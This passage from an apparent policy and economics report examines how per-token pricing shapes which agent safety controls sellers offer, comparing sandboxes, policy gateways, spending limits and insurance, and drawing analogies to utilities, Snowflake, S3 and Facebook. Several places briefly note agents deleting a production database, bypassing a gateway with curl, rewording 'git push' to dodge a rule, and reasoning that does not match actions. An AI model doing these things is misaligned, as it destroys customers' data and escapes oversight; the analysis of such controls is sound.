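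AIUC wanted to keep that freedom. For actions with serious consequences, it proposed wording that would let a bank use human approval, approval by two people, limits on value or automated monitoring, depending on the risk. One bank could accept a model that monitors transactions where another would require a fixed limit.

AIUC also asked the FSB to rely on records of what an agent did, such as its tool calls and the permissions it used, and to treat the model's explanation of its own reasoning as unverified. The reasoning a model displays may not match the steps it took. Following this advice also saves tokens, because ordinary code can record a tool call, while the model has to write an explanation.

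The US government has concentrated on data. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, drafted a contract clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Contracting officers would have had to include it in every GSA contract for AI capabilities. On June 17, the GSA proposed a revised clause whose narrower title refers to safeguarding data within language model systems.

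Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026), a law firm alert, groups the clause's new obligations under data protection, intellectual property and ethical AI development. The clause was still a proposal on July 20, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) described it in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Data rules can restrict where an agent sends information, but they do not by themselves require a sandbox, or a person's approval before the agent changes a record.

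AIUC-1 is the most specific of the three about how to restrict an agent's tools. Because it is voluntary, it corrects a seller's bias only when a buyer requires the certificate for the sale.

### What insurers exclude and what they cover

An insurer that pays for agents' mistakes has a direct reason to find out which safeguards work. Many insurers have avoided the question by excluding AI from their coverage. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) described insurers preparing such exclusions in August. By November, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026), exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury or damage to other people, and professional policies, which cover mistakes in a company's work. Most policyholders had not checked whether they were affected.

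Erin Kenneally, interviewed in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026), believes that insurers are removing AI coverage from policies faster than they are adding it. Her company, DLTASKOP, aims to sell underwriters the evidence they need to price AI risk, so it would benefit from alarm about the coverage gap. Hinton also reports that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. That figure warrants the same caution, but it suggests that an insurer cannot simply reuse its existing security questionnaire for agents.

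A blanket exclusion gives companies no reward for good controls, because they lose cover whether or not they use a sandbox. It may also exclude more than either the insurer or the policyholder expects. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, predicts disputes over the new wording and notes that AI already drafts marketing material and screens job applicants.

Cyber insurance doesn't fit agents well, for a different reason. Cyber insurers spent years defining what counts as a hack and when a policy should pay, as Rooprai and Saini (2026) explain in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*. PocketOS wasn't hacked, and its agent used a working key, so a policy that pays only after a break-in might not have covered the loss.

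A few companies do sell insurance for agents, and they tie it to controls. AIUC co-founder Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often require customers to take certain steps to become certified. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, describes itself as the first company with a live policy backed by AIUC-1. To qualify for this insurance, a seller needs the tool restrictions, logs and tests in the first part of the table above, but not a sandbox or human approval.

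The startup Harbor raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad calls before they happen, and insure the remaining risk with its own money, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). Because it would pay for the damage from any harmful actions it missed, Harbor should prefer the safeguards that prevent the most damage for their cost. It would gain from selling an unnecessary check only if it also charged for the tokens the check used.

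Insurance costs could easily exceed the profit from selling tokens. In the earlier model of the seller's gain, a premium increase of 16 cents per session would cancel what the seller earns from a mostly cached check.

But the premium might not rise that much, because a seller's liability insurance covers only what the seller owes under its contracts. The customer bears the rest of the loss, which its own policy may now exclude.

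### The price of 100,000 actions

The argument about per-token billing depends on the assumption that a deterministic control brings in almost no revenue. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell agent controls separately, each using a different billing unit, so this assumption can be checked against their prices.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a deterministic control called Policy as part of AgentCore, its set of services for running agents. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) explains how it works:

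1. The customer writes a rule in Cedar, a language for access rules, or in ordinary English, which AWS converts into Cedar.
2. AWS stores the rule outside the agent's code and attaches it to a gateway through which the agent's tool calls pass.
3. The gateway intercepts each call, compares it with the rules, and allows or denies it.

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* lists $0.000025 for each authorisation and $0.005 per 1,000 calls through the gateway. At one authorisation per action, 100,000 actions would cost $2.50 for authorisation and $0.50 for gateway calls. AWS's example multiplies the number of calls by the number of policies enforced on each, so a company with several policies may pay more.

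Google's Model Armor uses fixed rules and models to screen text for prompt injection, harmful content and leaks of sensitive data. Google charges 10 cents per million tokens after the first 2 million each month. If each action involves 1,000 tokens of text, screening 100,000 actions in a month costs $9.80.

Microsoft's Agent 365, which became generally available on May 1, gives each agent its own identity so that administrators can manage what the agent can access. Microsoft (2026) presents the product as protection against oversharing of data, misuse of tools and excessive permissions. It costs $15 a month for each human user, and the licence covers all agents acting for that user (Licensing School, *Agent 365 GA announcement*, 2026), with no fixed cap on the number of agents (Licensing School, *Agent 365 FAQs*, 2026). The Agent 365 charge for 100,000 actions in a month therefore depends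 entirely on how many people the agents work for.

The table compares these prices with the cost of the model-based check from earlier sections, which uses 10,000 Claude Opus 5.5 input tokens per action. The table also includes AgentCore's Code Interpreter, a sandbox where agents can run code.

| Control | Unit | Cost of 100,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentCore Policy and gateway | Authorisation and call | $3 |
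| Model Armor, 1,000 tokens per action | Token | $9.80 |
| Model Armor, 10,000 tokens per action | Token | $99.80 |
| Agent 365, all actions for one user | User | $15 |
| Agent 365, actions spread over 100 users | User | $1,500 |
| Code Interpreter, two minutes per action | Computing time | $365 |
| Model-based check, nine tenths cached | Token | $800 |
| Model-based check, uncached | Token | $4,000 |

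Policy can block a refund above $100, and Model Armor looks for hostile emails, but neither does the other's job. Policy covers only calls that pass through the gateway, so an agent that can open its own network connection, as the PocketOS agent did with curl, could bypass it.

A seller that cared only about revenue would still prefer the model-based check to Policy, even if each Policy authorisation carries a charge. In a session with 40 reviewed actions, AWS would collect about a tenth of a cent for Policy and the gateway, while the mostly cached check would bring in 32 cents.

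Forty two-minute sandbox runs on AWS cost about 15 cents, nearly half as much as the mostly cached check. Part of that pays for computing power the code would need anywhere, but AWS still collects it. A cloud company that charges for computing time therefore has a reason to sell isolation and favor long sessions, just as a model company has a reason to sell tokens.

A fee per user can also make a deterministic control profitable. Microsoft's $15 fee equals the revenue from the mostly cached check over about 47 sessions, and Microsoft collects it however many actions the agents take. At AWS's prices, Policy would cost as much only if a single user's agents took 500,000 actions a month. The premise therefore holds for coding agents that include their sandbox at no charge, but not for companies that bill for controls by another unit.

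Google's price also weakens the argument, because it shows that text can be screened for ten cents per million tokens, a fortieth of the input price of Opus 5.5. If cheap, specialised screening replaces checks by large models, sellers will have less revenue to protect. But it may not replace the checks used to determine what a user meant, which probably need a more capable model.

AWS also charges $0.13 per 1,000 tokens to convert rules from English into Cedar. That is $130 per million tokens, more than 30 times the input price of Opus 5.5. A 200-token rule costs 2.6 cents to convert, but AWS converts it only once.

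In the 100-call session, the English rule costs half a cent and Policy costs about 0.3 cents, so converting the rule to Cedar pays for itself after 13 sessions. Both sums are trivial compared with the cost of labour. Somebody still has to check that the Cedar version means the same as the English one, and an hour of an engineer's time costs more than 3 million authorisations do.

Since June, customers have also been able to put content screening in the same layer as these rules, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). AWS charges for the screening by use, so it now earns money from both kinds of safeguard at the same point in the agent's work. This gives it less reason to steer customers away from code than a company that sells only models.

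### Spending limits as a safeguard

A spending limit is a deterministic control that stops an agent once it has used a set amount of money or tokens. Companies that charge per token lose revenue when a limit takes effect, so how they handle limits is a direct test of whether that incentive affects their safety controls.

The difference between a hard stop and an alert matters most when nobody is watching. If an agent gets stuck at midnight and runs a new $2.30 session every ten minutes until somebody arrives at eight, it spends about $110. A hard stop at $20 would end the work before 1:30, but an alert wouldn't help if everyone was asleep.

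The products in this and earlier sections offer several kinds of stop.

| Product | What limits the spending | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot, individual plans | Credits run out unless the customer has set an additional budget | On |
| GitHub Copilot, company plans | The company stops further use or pays for more | The company decides |
| Claude Code, Pro and Max plans | The plan's usage limit, unless the customer buys usage credits | On |
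| Replit Missions | The customer's budget for the job | The customer sets it |
| AgentCore | Caps on steps, time and tokens in one run, and rate limits at the gateway | The customer sets them |
| TokenOps | Microsoft's free code refuses further model calls | The customer installs it |

Claude Code's limit protects Anthropic from extra costs, so it is not evidence of restraint. Copilot's individual plans are better evidence, because GitHub could earn more by letting subscribers exceed their credits and billing them afterwards, but it requires them to set a budget first. The reason could equally be concern for safety or a wish to avoid complaints about surprise charges on personal cards.

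AgentCore customers have to set up protection themselves. AWS describes the caps on steps, time and tokens as configurable, and lists them separately from its service quotas, which apply to every account to keep the platform stable. AWS doesn't charge extra for rate limits at the gateway, even though it earns less from customers who set them. This is some evidence against the argument that usage-based pricing discourages vendors from offering limits, though the limits would cost AWS little if most customers never set them.

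The amount an agent spends is a crude measure of the harm it does. The PocketOS agent deleted the database with a single call, and no sensible budget would have stopped it. A spending limit works best against harm that builds up, such as when an agent emails thousands of customers or repeats a faulty refund.

Even then, a limit on the actions themselves is more useful. AIUC suggests that financial firms track the maximum value and speed of the transactions an agent can make, and how long it takes to detect and contain an error. Multiplying these gives the worst-case loss. If a shop's agent can issue 20 refunds an hour of up to $100 each, and staff take eight hours to notice and stop a fault, the shop loses at most $16,000. A token budget doesn't give this assurance, because if each refund uses 5 cents of tokens, even a $10 budget allows 200 refunds, worth up to $20,000.

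AWS has begun to sell limits of this more useful kind. Its *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* introduces rules that apply to a sequence of actions, because Policy previously evaluated each request on its own. A customer could presumably use one to limit an agent to three refunds per session, or to block outgoing email after the agent has opened the payroll file. The first 100 such rules per policy engine add nothing to the authorisation charge.

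### Whether small customers benefit

Small customers can benefit from what large ones demand, because they often use the same product. ElevenLabs has more than three million voice agents in use, and AIUC's tests of its platform should help a dentist's appointment line as well as a bank. The GSA's clause could also apply to small companies, but only as suppliers, because it would bind any contractor that processed government data through a language model.

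This benefit does not extend to configuration. AIUC can confirm that a product can cap refunds, but each customer has to choose the cap. Large companies have staff to choose such settings and can enforce them through administrator controls in products such as Claude Code. A two-person company is more likely to keep the default settings.

The obstacle is the engineering time it takes to write rules, since AWS charges little to check actions against them. A company whose agents take 1,000 actions a month would pay AWS about 3 cents a month to check them all. In the earlier example, one rule took $400 of engineering time, which would pay for more than a thousand years of these checks. Only a company with a lot of agent work, or a lot to lose, will find it worthwhile to write many rules.

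Insurance is likely to widen the gap between large and small buyers. A large buyer can negotiate its own policy or make the seller accept more liability, while a small one usually takes the standard policy and contract. If its insurer has excluded AI and the seller has limited its liability, a small buyer bears nearly all the loss from an agent's mistake and has little power to make the seller add a control.

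Small customers therefore depend mainly on protections that sellers turn on for everybody, which customers get without having to know what to ask for. The Codex sandbox protects students as well as banks, and Replit's separate databases protect people who have never heard the term "production database".

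## Electricity, cloud services and advertising: earlier businesses with similar incentives

Electricity utilities, cloud companies and social media platforms also earn more when people use their products more. Each has had chances to help customers, or protect other people, in ways that reduced use. Only a handful of companies sell agents on a large scale, but economists have compared hundreds of utilities, and researchers have tested a simple limit on Facebook with thousands of users.

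### Electricity: paying a utility the same when customers save

A utility that charges by the kilowatt-hour profits from each extra unit it sells for more than the cost of producing it. This "throughput incentive" leaves the utility little reason to help customers use less electricity, as von Loessl and Wetzel (2019) explain in *Revenue decoupling and energy consumption*.

Suppose a utility sells 100 million kilowatt-hours a year at 15 cents each. Fuel costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and power lines, staff and other fixed costs total $9 million a year. The utility then helps its customers insulate their homes, and they use 5% less electricity.

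| | Before the saving | After, ordinary rates | After, decoupled rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 million | 95 million | 95 million |
| Price per unit | 15 cents | 15 cents | 15.53 cents |
| Revenue | $15 million | $14.25 million | $14.75 million |
| Fuel | $5 million | $4.75 million | $4.75 million |
| Fixed costs | $9 million | $9 million | $9 million |
| Profit | $1 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |

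At ordinary rates, a 5% cut in electricity use halves the utility's profit, because the utility loses its 10-cent margin on 5 million units. A seller of tokens also earns a margin on each unit, which gives it a reason to prefer safeguards that use tokens.

Decoupling removes the loss by adjusting rates so that the utility's allowed revenue does not depend on its sales. The regulator sets the allowed revenue, compares it with what the utility collected, and changes the next period's price to make up the difference. In the example, the allowed revenue is $10 million plus the cost of fuel, so the price rises by about half a cent, plus another half a cent for one year to recover the first year's shortfall. If customers use more than expected, the price falls, so the utility does not gain from extra sales either. Some regulators fix total revenue, while others fix revenue per customer, which allows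 for a growing population. By 2015, 13 American states and the District of Columbia had decoupled electricity rates.

Customers who do not cut their electricity use pay for part of the adjustment. At the new price, a household that cut its use from 10,000 to 9,500 units would pay $1,475 a year instead of $1,500, but one that still used 10,000 would pay $1,553. This worries critics because poor households often cannot afford insulation or new appliances.

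### Whether decoupled utilities did more to save energy

Most of the studies suggest that decoupled utilities did spend more on energy efficiency. *Decoupling and demand-side management* (Datta, 2019) compared American utilities between 2007 and 2011 and found that decoupled ones spent about $16 more per customer. *The Effects of Electric Utility Decoupling on Energy Efficiency* (Kahn-Lang, 2016) used data on 218 utilities from 2001 to 2010. According to von Loessl and Wetzel's summary, it found that decoupling reduced consumption indirectly, because utilities spent more on efficiency programmes and the programmes worked better.

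Von Loessl and Wetzel's analysis of 2001 to 2015 finds lower electricity consumption where utilities were decoupled. They accounted for state efficiency standards, which matters because a state that decouples its utilities may also be pressing them to save energy in other ways. But they describe the result as a correlation, and a state's general enthusiasm for saving energy is hard to measure.

Environmental groups that support decoupling reached a similar conclusion from five utilities in three states. Even so, NRDC concedes in *The Evidence Is In* that decoupling "does not guarantee that a utility will conserve more energy". Utility Dive reported that the groups also called for efficiency standards and financial incentives. In *Utility Business Models*, ACEEE likewise advises states that want more efficiency to reward utilities for meeting savings goals. A decoupled utility does not lose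 money when its customers save energy, but it has no financial reward for the effort of running an efficiency programme.

Utilities may also have used decoupling to their own advantage. Von Loessl and Wetzel describe a study by Brucal and Tarui, who followed about 200 utilities over 12 years and found that prices were significantly higher soon after decoupling. Prices rose when sales fell, but dropped much less when sales rose. In the example above, the utility would get its extra half cent in a year of low sales and keep some of it in a year of high sales.

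RAP (2016), a guide to decoupling for regulators, discusses another objection, that utilities want higher sales mainly to justify building more. A regulated utility usually earns a return on the money it invests in power stations and lines, so decoupling removes one reason to favour growth and leaves another. Salesforce's price per action has a similar weakness, because it rewards extra actions instead of extra tokens.

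### What a token seller could copy

The nearest equivalent to decoupling would be to sell safety checks at cost, so that the seller earned the same whether it used a model-based check or replaced it with code. A flat-rate plan goes further, since the seller saves the full cost of every token it avoids. The electricity studies suggest that sellers respond when reducing usage no longer loses them money. They also suggest that changing the price is not enough, and that a seller would also need a positive reason to build a sandbox.

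The rest of the arrangement depends on monopoly. A utility can recover lost revenue through higher prices because a regulator approves them and most customers cannot leave. If an agent seller raised its token price after usage fell, many customers could move to a rival. Unlike a monopoly, the agent seller also has a competitive reason to cut waste, so it may need less correction.

Energy savings are also easier to reward than safety. A regulator can estimate how much less electricity a town used after a utility insulated its homes, but prevented accidents are hard to count.

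### Snowflake's decision to sell less computing

Snowflake stores and analyses data for other companies, which pay for the computing they use. A faster query therefore costs them less, and Snowflake had no regulator to protect its revenue when it made its product more efficient. In Snowflake's *Q4 2022 Earnings Call* (2022), held on March 2, chief financial officer Michael Scarpelli told investors that improvements arriving over the following year would raise performance by 10% to 20% on average.

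Scarpelli expected these improvements to reduce the year's revenue by about $160 million before customers responded. Lower costs would then lead customers to bring more work to Snowflake, which would recover over $60 million. That left a net revenue loss of about $97 million, or 5% of the $1.88 billion to $1.9 billion in product revenue that Snowflake forecast. At its forecast gross margin of 74.5%, the lost sales would have brought in about $72 million in gross profit.

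Snowflake had already seen the effect on a small scale. In January it improved how it scheduled queries, and in three weeks customers spent $2 million less for the same number of queries. The drop was much bigger than Snowflake had expected, but it went ahead with the full release. Scarpelli said the company made such changes because they helped customers and expanded its market in the long run. Extra work usually began to arrive about six months later. The year before, Snowflake had compressed customers' data more tightly, which reduced what it could charge for storage.

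SiliconANGLE's *Snowflake shares clobbered on weak sales guidance* (2022) reported a sharp fall in after-hours trading and attributed it to a forecast of much slower growth. The efficiency gains explained only part of the slowdown. Even without the $97 million they were expected to take off revenue, Snowflake's forecast product revenue growth would have been little more than 70%, down from 106% the previous year.

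Snowflake's results that year were close to its forecasts. Snowflake (2022) reported first-quarter product revenue of $394 million, compared with a forecast of at most $388 million. The growth forecast that BNN Bloomberg (2023) reported the following March implies a full-year figure of about $1.93 billion, also slightly above Snowflake's own forecast.

Existing customers increased their spending more slowly. Snowflake measures this by net revenue retention, which compares the same customers' spending from one year to the next. The rate was 178% when Scarpelli made the forecast, meaning those customers were spending 78% more than a year earlier. It fell to 165% in October 2022 (Snowflake, 2022) and 158% in January 2023 (Snowflake, 2023). Scarpelli had predicted between 150% and 170%.

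These results do not show whether the efficiency improvements paid for themselves, because Snowflake's growth might have slowed even without them. Companies were examining their cloud bills more closely by then, and Microsoft and Amazon had also seen slower growth in services that charge by consumption.

If the same queries take 15% less computing, customers have to run about 18% more of them before a metered seller's revenue recovers. Snowflake expected to recover only about two fifths of the lost revenue in the first year and was relying on later years for the rest. An agent seller that replaced the mostly cached check with code would cut the bill for a session from $2.62 to $2.30, and customers would have to use about 14% more to make up the difference.

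### How far the Snowflake case applies to agents

Snowflake resembles an agent seller more closely than a utility does because it charges for use, has competitors, and sells to businesses that pay the bill themselves. Its decision shows that a metered seller can reduce what it sells.

Snowflake's customers, however, could easily see that a query returned the same answer and cost less. If an agent seller replaced a model-based check with a sandbox, customers would also see a lower bill, but they could not tell from it whether they were as well protected as before. The seller would have to persuade them that they were, and might get little credit for a change that also made the agent refuse some of their requests.

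Snowflake was also growing very fast. Its customers still had a lot of data and work to move to it, so lower prices could plausibly lead to more sales. Many agent sellers are in a similar position in 2026, but lower prices will be less likely to increase their sales once most customers have given agents all the work they want to.

### Amazon's bill for requests it refused

Amazon changed a billing rule in 2024 only after a complaint from Maciej Pocwierz, a software engineer, attracted wide attention. He had created a private storage area, or bucket, on Amazon's S3 service and uploaded a few test files. Two days later he owed more than $1,300. According to Slashdot's *How an Empty S3 Bucket Can Make Your AWS Bill Explode*, which quotes his account, the billing page listed nearly 100 million attempts to store files in a single day.

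Pocwierz had not made these requests. His bucket happened to have a name that a popular open-source tool used as a placeholder, so other people's copies of the tool were trying to save data there. S3 refused the requests because the senders had no permission, but Amazon charged him for them anyway.

Willison (2024), in a note with the same title as Pocwierz's post, put the charge at $5 per million requests, whether or not S3 accepted them. The 100 million requests would therefore have cost about $500, so other requests or charges must account for the rest of the bill. The rule applied even to buckets with the "requester pays" setting turned on. Anyone who knew a bucket's name could therefore run up its owner's bill on purpose. The Stack's *An attacker could run you up a huge AWS bill* reported that a quick search of GitHub had turned up the names of more than 63,000 buckets in one Amazon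 region.

Amazon refunded Pocwierz as an exception. After his post spread, Jeff Barr of AWS publicly accepted the complaint, and Amazon stopped charging for unauthorised requests that a customer had not initiated. Grafana Labs' *Grafana security update* (2024) described the change in late June, about two months after the post. The update covered unintended attempts, involving the company's own Loki software, to write to S3 buckets.

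Nothing suggests that Amazon wrote the rule to profit from other people's mistakes. Refusing a request uses some computing, and the charges were probably tiny compared with Amazon's total revenue. But Amazon had little financial reason to look for the problem, and customers could easily miss it because S3 did not log requests by default. Replit, too, released its planned separate databases only after a public complaint.

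The S3 access control was deterministic and worked perfectly, yet Amazon still earned money on each request the control refused. Agent customers face a related problem. Kairos, the defence that calls a model only for doubtful actions, used more tokens under attack than in ordinary runs. If costs rose in proportion, even a failed attack would add about 37 cents to the $2.30 session. A customer who pays by the token would pay the extra 37 cents, and the seller would earn its usual margin on it.

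Competition did not correct Amazon's rule before the complaint. Few companies choose a storage service based on who pays for refused requests, and few will choose an agent based on who pays when it rereads a hostile email. Sellers are more likely to compete on prices customers compare, as Snowflake did, than on rules customers discover only after something goes wrong.

A surprise bill is easier to publicise and to remedy than a weak safeguard. Pocwierz could show exactly how much he owed, and Amazon could refund it. A customer whose agent deletes a database may not know which missing control would have prevented it, and a refund will not restore the data.

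### Why an advertising business may avoid simple limits

A social media platform that sells advertising earns money from attention. It can deal with harmful posts by using moderators, fact-checkers or models trained to recognise them to judge posts one at a time, or by limiting how far or how fast any post spreads, regardless of its content. The limit is the deterministic control, because ordinary code can count shares without interpreting the post.

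Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 posts in a feed are harmful. Removing them individually affects only 1% of what the platform shows. About a quarter of the posts people saw on Facebook were reshares, according to R Street's *How Much Do Re-shares on Social Media Change Beliefs or Opinions?*, so removing every reshare would affect about 250 of every 1,000 posts, most of them harmless and many of them popular.

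A platform funded by advertising must pay to review individual posts, whereas an agent seller can bill customers for model-based checks. The platform still prefers reviewing posts to setting a general limit, because a limit would reduce use of the whole product. The closest parallel to such a limit for agents is a sandbox that stops long unattended sessions, which reduces sales even if the seller charges nothing for checks.

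### What happened when Facebook removed reshares

For *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, to test a feed with no reshared posts. They randomly assigned consenting adults to this feed or an ordinary one from September 24 to December 23, 2020, a period that included the American election. More than 14 million people saw an invitation, but only 7,730 became full respondents, by R Street's count, so participants may not have been typical users.

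In an experiment described in Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), people whose Facebook feeds contained no reshared posts spent 64% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, compared with 73% more for the control group. Removing reshares therefore reduced time on Facebook by about 5%. Clicks and reactions also fell, but people did not move to other platforms in significant numbers.

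The limit removed a quarter of posts but reduced time spent by only 5%, because Facebook filled the space with other material. The share of the feed made up of friends' posts was 10 percentage points lower, and posts from groups and pages took their place. If advertising revenue fell in line with time spent, 5% would still be a lot of money for a company of Meta's size to lose.

Limiting reshares on Facebook meant that people saw less political news, and the share of content from untrustworthy sources fell by nearly a third. People also clicked on partisan news less often. But they knew less about the news by the end of the study, because reshares had carried reliable as well as unreliable reporting. Guess and colleagues were less certain that this loss of knowledge would apply to all Facebook users.

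Contrary to their expectations, Guess and colleagues found no significant effect on political polarisation or on any individual political attitude they measured, including trust in the media and support for political violence.

In *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* (2023), Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for more than four years, and Juliana Schroeder warn against concluding that the spread of posts does no harm. They point out that three months is a short time to change settled political views, and that the people in the experiment had friends and relatives who still saw ordinary feeds. A test on individual users also cannot show how publishers and politicians would behave if provocative posts no longer spread so well.

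A later study of the same election, *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026), suggests the harm was smaller. It found that the average user saw relatively little content from sources that repeatedly published misinformation, and that a small group saw most of it. It found no effect on attitudes. A limit on everyone may therefore restrict many people to protect a few, just as a sandbox restricts all of an agent's sessions when most would have been harmless without it.

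### What Facebook's staff proposed

Internal documents show that some of Facebook's staff preferred simple limits. One undated note, *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, planned a month-long test in countries at risk of violence, excluding the United States. It compared three changes to the feed:

- slowing down posts that were moving quickly from one reshare to the next;
- showing fewer posts that had already passed through two or more reshares;
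- no longer promoting posts because a model predicted that people would share them.

The staff considered such measures "more defensible" than judging individual posts. They also expected the measures to help where Facebook lacked fact-checkers or its models worked poorly in the local language or context. Facebook had already reduced the spread of heavily reshared posts in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia, and the staff reported that this had cut inflammatory content. The plan described the measures as tools for a crisis, and the team intended to track their effect on visits and other growth metrics.

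A limit based on the number of reshares would have affected misinformation more than ordinary posts from Facebook pages, without analyzing the content of either. Social Media Today reported internal figures showing that 38% of views of misinformation in link posts and 65% of views of misinformation in photos came after two reshares, compared with about 20% of views of ordinary page posts.

Lost revenue does not explain all of Facebook's resistance. Time described a staff proposal to act against pages that grew by reposting already popular material. These pages accounted for nearly two thirds of the misinformation seen through pages but less than a fifth of all page views. Staff said this would not make people log in less often, but Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, appeared to discourage further research. *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*, by Cameron,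 Wodinsky and DeGeurin, cites documents suggesting a political motive for dropping other changes.

Facebook eventually adopted part of what its staff wanted. According to Iyer and Schroeder, it stopped favouring political posts that were likely to attract comments and reshares, and gave comments and shares less weight for all posts. A company that earns money from attention can therefore accept some loss of it, as Snowflake accepted some loss of usage. But Facebook kept the reshare button, and it used its strongest limits for emergencies in countries that probably brought in much less advertising revenue than the United States.

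### WhatsApp's limits on forwarding

WhatsApp, the messaging service that Meta also owns, limited how many chats any user could forward a message to. It had little choice about the type of safeguard, because it encrypts messages so that only the sender and recipient can read them. The app could count forwards without WhatsApp seeing what the messages said.

WhatsApp once let users forward a message to 20 chats at a time. It tested a limit of five in India and, after a six-month evaluation, extended it to all users in January 2019, as Nieman Lab reported. In April 2020, when rumours about COVID-19 were spreading, WhatsApp announced a limit of one chat at a time for messages that had already been forwarded many times. Since groups then held up to 256 people, forwarding a message once could reach about 5,100 people under the first limit, 1,275 under the second and 255 under the third.

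WhatsApp says its earlier limits cut total forwards by 25% worldwide. Two weeks after the 2020 change, the number of highly forwarded messages had fallen by 70%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in ‘viral message’ forwards after applying limits* (2020). Both figures come from the company and cover all kinds of messages, so they do not show how much misinformation the limits stopped. Some of the lost forwards were presumably jokes, prayers and useful health advice.

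Melo, Vieira and colleagues, in *Can WhatsApp Counter Misinformation by Limiting Message Forwarding?*, simulated the effect of WhatsApp's five-chat forwarding limit. They used data from public political groups in Brazil, India and Indonesia, linked groups that shared members, and modeled a false message as an infection spreading between them. A limit of five chats slowed the spread tenfold compared with a limit of 256, and in some cases as much as a hundredfold. Slower spread can matter a lot, because 80% of the images in their data disappeared within two days. But a message that people were very eager to share still reached the whole network quickly.

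Users also found ways around WhatsApp's measures. Fact-checkers in Brazil told Poynter (2018) that people were saving images to their phones and sending them as new messages, which removed the "forwarded" label. A coding agent can similarly avoid a rule against "git push" by writing the command differently. Both controls work as coded, but they may cover less than their designers intended.

WhatsApp carried no advertising at the time, so fewer forwards did not directly reduce its revenue. Its forwarding limit is therefore a good example of what a deterministic limit can achieve, but a poor test of whether a company will adopt one that reduces its revenue. Facebook, whose record is mixed, is a better test of that.

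### When other people bear the harm

Facebook's users do not pay for it, so they cannot demand a limit on reshares by threatening to buy from another company. They can leave, but the paying customers are advertisers, who generally want a large audience. Customers of agent products pay the seller directly, and a large customer can insist on a sandbox before signing a contract. This gives these customers more influence over safeguards than Facebook's users had over reshares.

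Much of the harm from a false post also falls on people who had no say in how the platform worked, such as the targets of a rumour that leads to violence. When an agent deletes a database, the customer who chose the agent usually suffers the most. That customer therefore has a strong reason to want a control that works, and the seller has a reason to provide one to keep the customer.

Agents can harm outsiders too. Suppose a company uses one to send sales emails, and the agent writes to 50,000 strangers with a false claim about a competitor. The seller has billed for the tokens, the company may have gained some customers, and neither bears most of the harm. The customer pressure that led agent sellers to adopt sandboxes would be much weaker here. An hourly cap on how many people an agent can contact would work like WhatsApp's limit and wouldn't require a model to judge each message, but the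 people it would protect don't choose the product or its settings.
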